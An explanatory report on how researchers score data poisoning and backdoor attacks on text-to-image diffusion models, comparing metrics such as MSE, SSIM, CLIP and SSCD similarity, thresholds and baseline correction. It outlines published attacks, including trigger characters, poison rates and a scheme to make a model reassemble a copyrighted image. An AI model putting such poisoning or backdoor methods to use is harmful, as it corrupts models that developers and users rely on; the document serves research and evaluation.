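# Measuring the success of data poisoning and backdoor attacks on image generators

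## What these attacks try to achieve and why success is hard to score

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds manipulated examples to the model's training data so that the trained model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word or a foreign character. Researchers have published such attacks on text-to-image models since 2022, and they usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of generated images that count as successes under a stated rule. The rule differs from paper to paper, so two attack success rates may measure different things.

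### How the models learn and draw

Most of the attacks target diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model on captioned images, often hundreds of millions of them from the web. At each training step the program takes an image, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network estimate that noise. The network receives the noisy image, a number giving the noise level, and the caption in numerical form. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its squared error, which Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, write as

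$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $c$ is the caption. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image to save computation.)

When someone uses the finished model, the prompt takes the caption's place and the image starts as pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat until a picture is left. The starting noise depends on a random seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. A poisoned model therefore tends to produce certain images, and researchers have to generate many images to estimate how strong that tendency is.

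The training objective doesn't check whether captions are true. If enough pictures of cats have captions about dogs, the network reduces its error by drawing cats for "dog". The attacker also has fewer correct examples to outweigh than the size of the dataset suggests. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 0.1% of the images in a large public training set went with the word "dog".

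### Poisoning is a method, a backdoor is a result

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters instead. Either attack can create a backdoor, and data poisoning can also do damage that needs no trigger.

Data poisoning and backdoors occur both separately and together. Shan and colleagues poison training data so that an ordinary word stops working for every user, without a trigger. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor purely by adding images to a dataset. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) retrains only the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers, and its trigger can be a single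 Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a paper on malicious add-on files for image generators, sorts earlier backdoors into data poisoning, model editing, and personalisation, which means teaching a model a new concept from a few pictures. Titles can mislead, since Zhai and colleagues have "data poisoning" in theirs but their attacker controls the whole training process.

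Researchers can score a backdoor attack by running the same prompt through the same model with and without the trigger and comparing the images. If the attack has no trigger, they need a second, unpoisoned model for comparison.

### What the attacker wants in the picture

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, divides the attacker's targets into five types. Four come from existing attacks, and the paper introduces the fifth, the added object.

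| Target | What the triggered image should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | One particular image, whatever else the prompt describes | "Latte coffee" in the prompt produces a preset picture of a cat |
| Patch | The requested scene with a fixed pattern on top | A small preset image fills the top-left corner |
| Replaced object | The requested scene with one object exchanged | A prompt for a dog in an upturned umbrella produces a cat in the umbrella |
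| Added object | The requested scene with something extra | "Dog" produces a dog and a zebra |
| Style | The requested scene in a style of the attacker's choice | The picture comes out as a black-and-white photo |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. One attack by Struppek and colleagues makes the generator ignore the user's prompt and follow a different description, so a request for boats on a lake produces a portrait of the singer Rick Astley. Lin and colleagues classify it as object replacement, along with attacks that aim to change a dog in the image but keep the umbrella.

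Three further goals fall outside this taxonomy. One is to corrupt a concept. Shan and colleagues poisoned models so that all prompts about dogs, including "a large dog driving a car", produced cats. They proposed the method as a deterrent that artists and publishers could use against companies that scrape their work without permission.

Another goal is to make the model reproduce a protected image. The attacker in the scenario of Wang and colleagues owns the copyright to a picture and wants grounds to sue the company that trained the model. Putting the picture itself into the training data would give the scheme away, so the attacker cuts it into about five recognisable elements, has other software paint a new scene around each, and captions each scene with a phrase for its element. A prompt that lists all the phrases then leads the trained model to reassemble the original. Wang and colleagues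 state the goal as a pair of inequalities:

$$F(\text{generated image}, x^t) > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in \text{poison}} F(x, x^t) < \tau$$

$F$ measures the similarity of two images and $x^t$ is the protected picture. The output must resemble $x^t$ closely enough to infringe, but no poison image may resemble it closely enough to be noticed. The legal standard is "substantial similarity", which a person would ordinarily judge. *ME* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of attack, also aims for output "similar enough to violate the copyrights". Scoring either attack means using a number in place of a legal judgement.

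The last goal is to make images useless to anyone who trains a model on them. The tools Glaze and Mist slightly alter an artist's pictures before publication, so that someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on 10 or 20 of them fails to capture the style. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies the same idea against textual inversion, a common personalisation technique. The "attacker" here is the owner of the pictures, and the score is reversed, so less resemblance between the generated images and the originals means better protection.

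### Why a classifier has an obvious success rate

Suppose someone backdoors a traffic-sign classifier so that it labels any sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". To score the attack, a researcher shows the classifier 1,000 other signs with the sticker and counts how often it answers "speed limit". This requires no interpretation, because the classifier picks one label from a short list and the attacker chose the target label in advance.

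An image generator's output can't be checked against a list of right answers. Struppek and colleagues wrote in 2022 that success in their setting "has a more qualitative character" than a single rate can easily describe, so they used several measures of similarity instead. Two of these compare only the numerical representations of prompts, before the model generates an image.

In some of their own images, parts of the user's original request survived alongside the attacker's content. Whether such an image is a success depends on how complete a takeover the attacker wanted. Shan and colleagues scored the attack as a failure when a classifier labelled a poisoned model's image "dog", but one of those dogs had six legs. When they asked people to rate these supposedly correct images, usability was down to 40% with 25 poison samples in the training data and 20% with 50. Their rule therefore missed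 some of the attack's damage, but it was also too lenient, because any label other than "dog" counted as a success. An attack meant to produce cats would also have earned credit for a horse.

### Turning pictures into numbers

Many scores avoid a yes-or-no verdict and measure how close two things are. They rely on an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The list is the image's embedding, and training arranges embeddings so that images which are alike, in whatever sense the training rewarded, point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

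$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

An encoder that returned only two numbers might give a generated image the embedding (3, 4) and the target image (4, 3). Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each embedding has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A third image at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the generated one, since 3×4 − 4×3 = 0. An image at (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 to it, because it points the same way and the formula ignores length. The 0.96 is the cosine of an angle in one particular network's embedding space, so it does not mean that the two pictures are 96% alike.

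Real embeddings are longer. Those of SSCD, one of the encoders below, have 512 numbers in the version that *MONET* (2026) used to remove near-duplicates from a large image collection. Three encoders recur in this literature, and what each one ignores follows largely from its training:

- CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and it embeds text as well as images, so it can compare a picture with a sentence.
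- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, learned without labels, by training one network to match another's output on different crops of the same image.
- SSCD, from Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, learned to recognise altered copies of an image, where a copy must come from the same two-dimensional source and a second photo of the same object does not qualify.

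### Five choices behind every number

Reporting a success score requires choosing the prompts, the number of images, the judge or encoder, the threshold and the baseline. Four of the studies in this report made the following choices.

| Study | Prompts | Images | Judge or encoder | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Everyday captions with a trigger inserted | 100 per backdoor | CLIP similarity to the target description | None; they report the average | Clean model prompted with the target description |
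| Shan and colleagues | "A photo of" the concept, or a painting in its style | 1,000 | CLIP as a classifier; 185 human raters | Any label but the right one; the two lowest of five ratings | Clean models, under 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One trigger prompt per target | 100 for each of 20 targets | SSCD similarity to the protected image | Above 0.5 | Sample images from clean models |
| Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM* | Everyday captions about burgers, drinks and coffee | About 21,000 in all | CLIP as a classifier; a captioning model | Brand is the top label, or appears in the caption | Unattacked version of each model |

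Short prompts are an easy test because "a photo of a dog" contains little that could compete with the attack. Lin and colleagues suspect this is why one patch attack did poorly in their benchmark, which used fuller descriptions than the bare template its inventors had used. Recent papers use more careful tests. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests its backdoor on 100 prompts written by GPT-5 that were not used to plant it. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares backdoor detection methods using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, on models that include the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

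A measured success rate is more precise when it is based on more images. If each image succeeds independently with probability $p$, the standard error of a rate from $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way (two standard errors) with 100 images, and by about 3 with 1,000. The result also depends on how a study combines its images. Wang and colleagues use the share of 100 images that pass as their main rate. To find when an attack first works during training, they generate nine images and count the attack as successful if at least one passes. If each image independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of nine will pass 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% of the time.

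The method used to judge the images can change an attack's measured success rate more than most changes to the attack itself. Vice and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that prompts for coffee, burgers and drinks tended to produce images of Starbucks, McDonald's and Coca-Cola products. A classifier that sorted images into plain product, branded product or anything else found the brand in 88% of them. A captioning model mentioned the brand unprompted in only 39%. Both figures are called success rates. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a study of backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3, defines its rate as the fraction of triggered prompts whose image satisfies the attack objective, which could fit either method. *BlackMirror* (2026) uses a model that answers questions about images, with a different question for each type of attack.

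A similarity threshold applies only to the encoder it was chosen for. Wang and colleagues took their infringement threshold of 0.5 for SSCD from earlier work on copying and checked it visually on two example images. They also measured the similarity between 400 Pokémon pictures and their nearest neighbours in the clean training set. The average was 0.49 with SSCD, just below the threshold, and 0.88 with CLIP. Applying the 0.5 threshold to CLIP scores would therefore classify a typical pair of different Pokémon as infringement.

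The baseline rate is the success rate that the same rule gives for an unpoisoned model, and it is often well above zero. Vice and colleagues report their 88% as 6.15 times the unattacked model's rate, which puts the baseline near 14%. For another generator, DeepFloyd-IF, their figures imply that the clean model already drew branded-looking food and drink that counted as a success about 22% of the time. Struppek and colleagues use the word "baseline" differently. They gave the clean model the target description openly and measured how well its images matched, so their figure shows roughly how high a successful attack should score. A reader who mistook it for a harmless model's score would badly underrate the attack.

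## Comparing the output with a fixed target image, pixel by pixel

If an attacker wants one exact picture, a researcher can compare each generated image with it pixel by pixel. The two standard measures are mean squared error (MSE) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

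Here $x$ is the generated image, $y$ is the target, and $N$ is the number of pixel values, three per pixel in a colour image. Identical images have an MSE of 0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible MSE is 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same two images would have four times the MSE, so MSEs are comparable only when the pixel values use the same scale.

SSIM compares brightness and pattern separately:

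$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The first factor compares the two images' average brightness, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$. The second compares their contrast and structure, using the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, which measure how much the pixels in each image vary, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when both images are light and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually applies the formula to small windows and averages the results. A perfect copy scores 1, and an image with nothing in common with the target scores about 0.

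Suppose half of a target's pixels are 0.3 and half are 0.7. A copy that is 0.2 brighter everywhere has an MSE of 0.04. A blank grey image at 0.5 has the same MSE, because it also differs from the target by 0.2 at every pixel. But the brighter copy has an SSIM of about 0.95, because only the brightness factor falls, while the blank image has an SSIM close to 0, because it has no pattern.

### BadDiffusion and its baselines

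Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, used both measures on their BadDiffusion attack. Their generator takes no prompt and turns random noise into pictures like those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photos. The trigger is a grey box added to the noise. The attacker alters a share of the training images (the poison rate) and also changes the training objective. For each model, they generated 10,000 images from noise containing the trigger and averaged the scores. The table gives their results for three targets after they fine-tuned an existing model for 50 passes through the training data.

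| Poison rate | "Corner" pattern: MSE / SSIM | Hat: MSE / SSIM | Shoe: MSE / SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 / 0.001 | 0.241 / 0.000 | 0.338 / 0.000 |
| 5% | 0.0532 / 0.420 | 0.158 / 0.312 | 0.102 / 0.626 |
| 10% | 0.0026 / 0.964 | 0.0070 / 0.967 | 0.0063 / 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.000148 / 0.996 | 0.000012 / 1.000 | 0.000020 / 1.000 |

Chou and colleagues' SSIM figures suggest that their fine-tuned models needed a 10% poison rate, although the team concluded that 5% is enough in most settings. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, the average SSIM was between 0.27 and 0.65 at a 5% poison rate, and about 0.92 or higher at 10%. Longer training also made a large difference. When they trained a model from scratch for 400 passes, a 5% poison rate was enough to reduce the Corner error to 0.000046, with an SSIM of 0.999.

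The clean model's error depends on the target, so the same MSE can mean failure for one target and partial success for another. After ten passes at a 5% poison rate, the Corner attack had achieved almost nothing, with an MSE of 0.105 and an SSIM of 0.003. The shoe attack in the table had nearly the same MSE, 0.102, but an SSIM of 0.626. Dividing each attack's MSE by the clean model's MSE for the same target makes the difference clear, since the Corner attack still had 99% of the clean model's error and the shoe attack had 30%.

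These baselines probably measure the distance between the target and a black image. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later attack with a nearly invisible trigger, mentions that unpoisoned generators of this type produce black images from noise containing the trigger. An ordinary photo could be closer to the target than a black image is, or further from it.

### What an average hides

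Average MSE does not show how the error is spread over the images. Suppose an unrelated image has an MSE of 0.15 against the target. An attack that reproduces the target exactly 80% of the time and produces an unrelated image otherwise has an average MSE of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. An attack that never reproduces the target exactly, but always produces a version with every pixel off by about 0.17, also has an average MSE of about 0.03.

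Reporting SSIM as well as MSE gives some evidence of whether the models mostly either succeeded or failed outright. If every image from the Corner model at a 5% poison rate were either a perfect copy or black, the MSE would imply that 1 − 0.0532/0.106 ≈ 50% were perfect copies, and the SSIM would imply about 42%. For the hat, the two estimates are 34% and 31%. This rough agreement suggests that they did, but confirming it would require the scores of individual images.

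### Five fixed-image attacks compared

In 2025, Lin and colleagues compared five attacks, all with a picture of a cat as the target, and averaged the MSE over 10,000 images. Besides BadDiffusion, they tested TrojDiff, which blends a picture of Hello Kitty into the noise, and InviBackdoor, which was designed for triggers too faint to notice. The other two attacks come from *VillanDiffusion* (2023), a follow-up by Chou, Chen and Ho that extends BadDiffusion to more kinds of generator. Lin and colleagues call the text-to-image version VillanCond.

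| Attack | Generator | Poison rate | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanCond | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 generator | 10% | 0.020 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10 generator | 10% | 0.030 |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10 generator | 10% | 0.070 |
| InviBackdoor | CIFAR-10 generator | 10% | 0.095 |

Lin and colleagues say the five attacks generally perform at a similar level, although the largest error is 95 times the smallest. VillanCond's lead is hard to interpret because it was tested on a different generator and at ten times the poison rate. They also don't report a clean model's error for the cat, so a reader can't tell how close an error of 0.095 is to complete failure.

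When Lin and colleagues raised the poison rate to 30%, the errors of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion fell below 0.00003. TrojDiff's error stayed at 0.07 at every rate from 10% to 90%. They suggest that this is because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the dataset instead of altering existing ones. Every TrojDiff image may also differ from the target by the same amount, perhaps in brightness, but a fixed share of failed images could produce the same average error.

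Different studies can also measure very different errors for the same attack. Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion on larger pictures of faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger, a cat as the target and a 50% poison rate. After 100 passes through the data, the MSE was 0.000017, compared with 0.385 for the clean model. Lin and colleagues also used a glasses trigger, a cat target and a 50% poison rate, but they trained for 50 passes and measured an MSE of 0.26. They suggest that the attack may need more training on high-resolution images.

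### From pixel error to a success rate

To get a success rate from pixel error, a researcher sets a threshold and counts the images that pass. In *VillanDiffusion*, an image counts as 1 if its error is below a threshold $\phi$ and as 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb{1}\left(\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y})<\phi\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the generated image. Confusingly, the paper's name for this score is "MSE threshold", so a higher "MSE threshold" means a more successful attack. The authors also computed the score for images from prompts without the trigger. When adding the trigger barely changed the caption's embedding, the target appeared about as often without the trigger as with it, which a success rate for triggered prompts alone would not have shown.

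The choice of $\phi$ can change which attack looks better. The two imaginary attacks that both average 0.03 have success rates of 80% and 0% with $\phi$ = 0.01, but 80% and 100% with $\phi$ = 0.05.

Two later papers report success rates without enough detail to reproduce them. Han and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of triggered samples that produce the target image, but they don't give a threshold for a match or say who or what judges it. They report 100% for their own attack at a 5% poison rate, against 56% for VillanDiffusion. In one test at a 2% poison rate, they also report 100% while noting that "not all the sampled target images have high quality", so they must count visibly imperfect copies as successes.

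The number of images behind these rates is also unclear. Han and colleagues averaged MSE and SSIM over 10,000 images, but they may have counted successes in a grid of 16 samples, because 56% is close to 9 out of 16 and another of their rates, 43.75%, is exactly 7 out of 16. If so, 100% is weak evidence of a perfect attack, because a model that succeeds 83% of the time would still succeed on all 16 samples about 5% of the time.

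Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BadRSSD*, attack a diffusion model that developers train both to generate images and to extract useful features from them. Their main text calls an attack successful when its MSE and a measure of ordinary image quality meet "predefined thresholds", without giving the values. The supplement to *BadRSSD* has a different rule, which uses SSIM and applies to each image:

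$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{SSIM}\left(f(x_i),y\right)>\tau\right]$$

In this formula, $f(x_i)$ is the output for the $i$-th poisoned input, $y$ is the target, and $N$ is now the number of images. The supplement gives no value for the threshold $\tau$ either.

The missing value matters because the reported numbers imply that the threshold is lenient. *BadRSSD* lists a success rate of 94.67%, an average MSE of 0.1209 and an average SSIM of 0.823. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all three figures describe the same images, the failed images would contribute only 0.053 to the average MSE even if each had the maximum error of 1. The successful images would then need an average MSE of at least 0.07, equivalent to every pixel being off by about 0.27. Those images would not be exact copies of the target, though they may well be recognisable.

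Which version of an attack is better can also depend on the measure. Removing one part of BadRSSD's training objective raised the success rate slightly to 95.16%, but worsened the MSE to 0.1789 and lowered the SSIM to 0.768. This can happen when a few more images cross the threshold while the images overall move further from the target.

### When the target is only a patch

Zhai and colleagues planted a 128×128-pixel patch in the top-left corner of images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and left the rest of the scene to the prompt. At that model's standard size of 512×512, the patch covers one sixteenth of the image. The MSE of the whole image would mostly reflect the scene, which has no fixed target. They therefore compared only the pixels in the patch region $P$:

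$$\mathrm{MSE}_P=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

$|P|$ is the number of pixel values in the region. Zhai and colleagues averaged this error over images from 1,000 everyday captions with the trigger added. They also used the error to test whether the backdoor survives further training. After 10,000 more steps on ordinary data, the patch error was still only 0.068. When they added the trigger to the start of some of the new captions but left the patch out of the pictures, the error quickly rose to that of an unattacked model.

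The patch error covers only the pixels inside the patch. An image with a perfect patch and random noise around it would score 0, so a researcher has to check separately that the requested scene is still there. The method also fails when the patch is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, a type that Lin and colleagues include in the same category. The scene shows through the pattern everywhere, so there is no separate region to compare.

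### Shifted and recoloured copies

Pixel error can be high even when anyone would recognise the target. For example, the target might be a white 8×8 square on a black 32×32 image. If the attacked model draws the square 8 pixels too far to the right, 64 pixels are wrongly black and 64 are wrongly white, so the MSE is 128/1,024 = 0.125. A completely black image gets only the 64 pixels of the square wrong, so its MSE is 0.0625, half that of the shifted square, even though it doesn't show the target at all.

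SSIM has the same problem because it also compares pixels at the same positions. Applied to the whole image at once, without the small constants, the formula gives the shifted square an SSIM of about −0.07, slightly worse than the score of an unrelated image.

Changing the colour has a similar effect on MSE. If the target square is pure red and the model draws it in pure blue, two of the three colour values are wrong at each pixel in the square. If the model outputs a black image instead, only the red value is wrong, so the blue square has twice the error.

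These errors are appropriate if the attacker needs an exact copy, but misleading if any recognisable version is enough. The latter is true of the copyright attacks, which researchers usually score by comparing embeddings instead.

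## Success rates decided by classifiers, question-answering models and people

When any recognisable version of the target is enough, a researcher can show each image to a judge and count the successes. The judge may be a classifier, a question-answering model or a person. For $N$ generated images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i)$$

where $J(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge counts the image as a success and 0 if not. The images come from prompts that the attack is meant to affect, which means prompts containing the trigger for a backdoor and prompts naming the poisoned concept for an attack without one. The formula is only an average, so the number depends on what $J$ counts.

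### Target present or request missing

A targeted rule counts an image as a success if the attacker's target appears in it, while an untargeted rule counts it if the concept the user asked for is missing. For example, if an attacker wants prompts for dogs to produce cats, the targeted rule counts images with a cat and the untargeted rule counts images without a dog.

| The image shows | Targeted rule: is there a cat? | Untargeted rule: is the dog missing? |
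|---|---|---|
| A cat | Success | Success |
| A horse | Failure | Success |
| Random noise | Failure | Success |
| A dog and a cat | Success | Failure |
| A dog with six legs | Failure | Failure |

Whether to count any wrong image as a success, or only the kind the attacker intended, depends on the attacker's goal. An artist trying to spoil a scraper's model benefits from any wrong image, including noise, so it is reasonable to count them all. A company that wants its logo in pictures of coffee gains nothing from noise, so only pictures with the logo should count.

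The table applies to judges that can report two animals at once, or none. Many classifiers instead give every image exactly one label, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and the targeted rate can't be the higher of the two. These classifiers also have to label noise. If a classifier with 91 labels spread noise images evenly over them, about 99% would count as untargeted successes and about 1% as targeted ones. In practice, the noise images would probably get only a few of the labels, and an attacker whose target was one of them would get undeserved credit.

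### Images from a model that has collapsed

Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin an image generator. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned images. For each concept they poisoned, 40 of the images had a caption about that concept but showed something else. They then prompted the model for 1,000 concepts, including at least 500 they had not poisoned, and generated five images of each.

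Ding and colleagues counted an image as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images passed. Subtracting their accuracy figures from 100% gives untargeted success rates.

| Number of poisoned concepts | Rate for poisoned concepts | Rate for concepts never poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean model) | n/a | 10.0% |
| 100 | 36.2% | 34.4% |
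| 250 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| 500 | 62.6% | 66.0% |

With 500 poisoned concepts, two thirds of the images for concepts that nobody had attacked would count as successful attacks. A targeted rule would have counted few of these images. Ding and colleagues looked at the model's attention maps, which show which parts of an image the network associates with each word. Most looked like scattered noise with no object.

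The same untargeted rule also gives a high rate for a very different kind of damage. When the team poisoned a single concept, using 1% of the training data, 88% of the images for that concept failed the accuracy test. But 92% still passed an automatic test of visual appeal, so the model was mostly producing attractive pictures of the wrong thing. The 88% and 66% rates alone don't show that one model was producing what the attacker wanted while the other had broken down.

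Similarity scores alone can also understate the damage to a model. After the same poisoning of 500 concepts, many of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were a single block of colour, yet 71.5% of its images passed the CLIP similarity threshold. Only 11.6% passed both that threshold and the visual appeal test. About 60% passed on similarity but failed on visual appeal, and an untargeted rule based on similarity alone would count these as failed attacks. Ding and colleagues recommend requiring an image to pass both tests.

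### Nightshade's classifier and its human raters

In 2023, Shan and colleagues used both a classifier and people to score their Nightshade attacks. They trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd-IF) with 100,000 images each. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) and generated 1,000 images per concept.

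The classifier was a "zero-shot" use of CLIP, which means that nobody trained it for this particular task. The program embeds the image, embeds a short text for each possible label, and chooses the label whose text is most similar to the image:

$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(x),\mathrm{CLIP}(t_k)\big)$$

Here $t_k$ is the text for label $k$. The labels were the 91 objects for an object prompt and the 30 styles for a style prompt. Any label except the requested one counted as a success for the attacker. The clean generators had success rates below 8% by this measure.

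The choice of labels matters because some overlap. The style list includes Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism, so a request for Cubism counts as a successful attack if CLIP labels the painting "Analytical Cubism". The object list includes both "person" and "lawyer". Shan and colleagues found that a simple version of their attack worked better on styles than on objects, and suggested this was because a style affects the whole image. Overlapping labels may also have contributed to the difference. The clean rate below 8% limits this effect on average, but the rate for an individual style could be much higher.

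For the human score, 185 people recruited online each rated 20 randomly selected images. They used a five-point scale, from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate", to rate how accurately the prompt described the image. The two lowest ratings counted as a successful attack, so the middle rating counted as a failed one.

The simple attack paired pictures of one concept with captions about another. On the generator trained from scratch, people gave it higher success rates than CLIP did:

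| Poison samples per concept | Success rate from people | Success rate from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 92% |

On the three pre-trained generators, both methods gave about 85% with 750 poison samples and more than 90% with 1,000.

One possible reason for the gap is that CLIP can still label a badly deformed dog "dog" when a person would say the prompt doesn't describe the image accurately. Another is that people may be stricter than CLIP about all generated images, including good ones. These explanations are hard to separate because Shan and colleagues report a clean-model rate only for CLIP. The human figures are also less precise, since the 185 people gave 3,700 ratings in total, spread over four generators, two attacks and several amounts of poison, while CLIP labelled 1,000 images for every concept.

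The low usability ratings of the images that CLIP labelled correctly support the first explanation. The ratings come from tests of the team's optimised attack, which hides the poison in pictures that look normal for their captions. With 50 poison samples, the attack's measured success rate was already 70–80%. If the 20% usability reported for that number of samples is the share of the remaining images that people found usable, only about 4–6% of all the images were both correctly labelled and usable. A clean model's images of dogs might not have got a perfect usability score either, but usability was twice as high with half as many poison samples, which suggests that the attack caused much of the damage.

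Shan and colleagues also poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion XL and measured the success rate for about 1,900 unrelated concepts. It stayed at 5–6% even with 300 poison samples, compared with 97% for the poisoned concept. This helps rule out a general collapse and shows that the attack was specific to the poisoned concept and closely related ones. The attack also worked with longer prompts. With 200 samples, the success rate was 91% for "a photo of" the concept and 89–91% for longer prompts that changed its setting, viewpoint, style or properties.

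### Correcting for the baseline rate

A success rate includes images that would have counted as successes without any attack. If the baseline rate is $b$, one way to remove them is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

Suppose the attack takes over a share $s$ of the images and the judge counts all of them as successes. The other images are like a clean model's, so the judge also counts a share $b$ of them as successes. The measured rate is then $s+(1-s)b$, and solving for $s$ gives the formula.

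For Nightshade's simple attack with 500 samples, CLIP gave a success rate of 77%. Correcting for a baseline of 8% gives (0.77 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 75%. With 1,000 samples, the correction lowers the rate from 92% to 91%. These changes are small because the baseline is low and the attack is strong.

The correction matters more when a judge uses finer categories. Ding and colleagues also trained a generator on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, many of them specific animal breeds. A standard ImageNet classifier mislabeled 26.5% of the clean generator's images. After the team poisoned ten classes, the classifier mislabeled 98.7% of images for those classes and 27.6% for the rest. The corrected rates are 98% and 1.5%, so nearly all the wrong labels in the other classes reflect the baseline error rate rather than the poisoning.

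Dividing the success rate by the baseline is less informative. Vice and colleagues' 88% success rate was 6.15 times the unattacked model's rate of about 14%. With a baseline of 1%, the ratio would have been 88, but the corrected rate would only have risen from 86% to just under 88%.

The formula assumes that an image the attack takes over was as likely as any other to pass without it. This may be false, because a generator that already struggles with a concept may be easiest to poison on the prompts it gets wrong. With a measured rate of 50% and a baseline of 20%, the formula gives 37.5%. If the attack affected only images that would otherwise have failed, the true share would be 30%. If it also took over all the images that would have passed anyway, the true share would be 50%. In general, the true share lies between $\mathrm{ASR}-b$ and $\mathrm{ASR}$, so papers should report both numbers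 as well as any corrected rate.

The other assumption is that images the attack does not take over look like those from a clean model. This fails when the poisoned model collapses. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 ImageNet classes, the wrong-label rate for unpoisoned classes rose to 81%, or 74% after correction, although the attack had no target for those classes. A better baseline for a collapsed model is its own wrong-label rate on unattacked concepts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 poisoned concepts, that baseline is 66.0%, and the rate for the poisoned concepts is 62.6%. The corrected rate is therefore about −10%, which shows no sign of an effect specific to the attacked concepts.

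### Trained classifiers and yes-or-no questions

Backdoor researchers usually want to know whether a particular target appears in the generated image. According to Lin and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues trained three separate yes-or-no classifiers to detect their different targets. A classifier can learn what matters for its target, but each new target needs a new classifier, which Lin and colleagues consider slow and inflexible. A classifier may also be unreliable on images unlike its training data, such as the output of a collapsed model.

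Vice and colleagues avoided training a judge for each target, but their captioning model mentioned the brand in only 39% of images, while their classifier detected it in 88%. A caption such as "a cup of coffee on a table" counts as a failure even if the cup has a Starbucks logo, because the model was not asked about logos. The 39% therefore probably understates how often the brand was visible, though it may be closer to how often someone would notice the brand without looking for it.

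*Tuning Just Enough*, the 2026 study of Stable Diffusion 3, used two kinds of model to judge whether an attack succeeded. For replaced objects and added styles, it fine-tuned a small CLIP model as a yes-or-no classifier for each target. For attacks that replace the whole scene or change an action, it put a yes-or-no question about the target to BLIP, an older model that answers questions about images. The clean model's success rate was 0% for all four types of target, so correcting for this baseline would not change the results.

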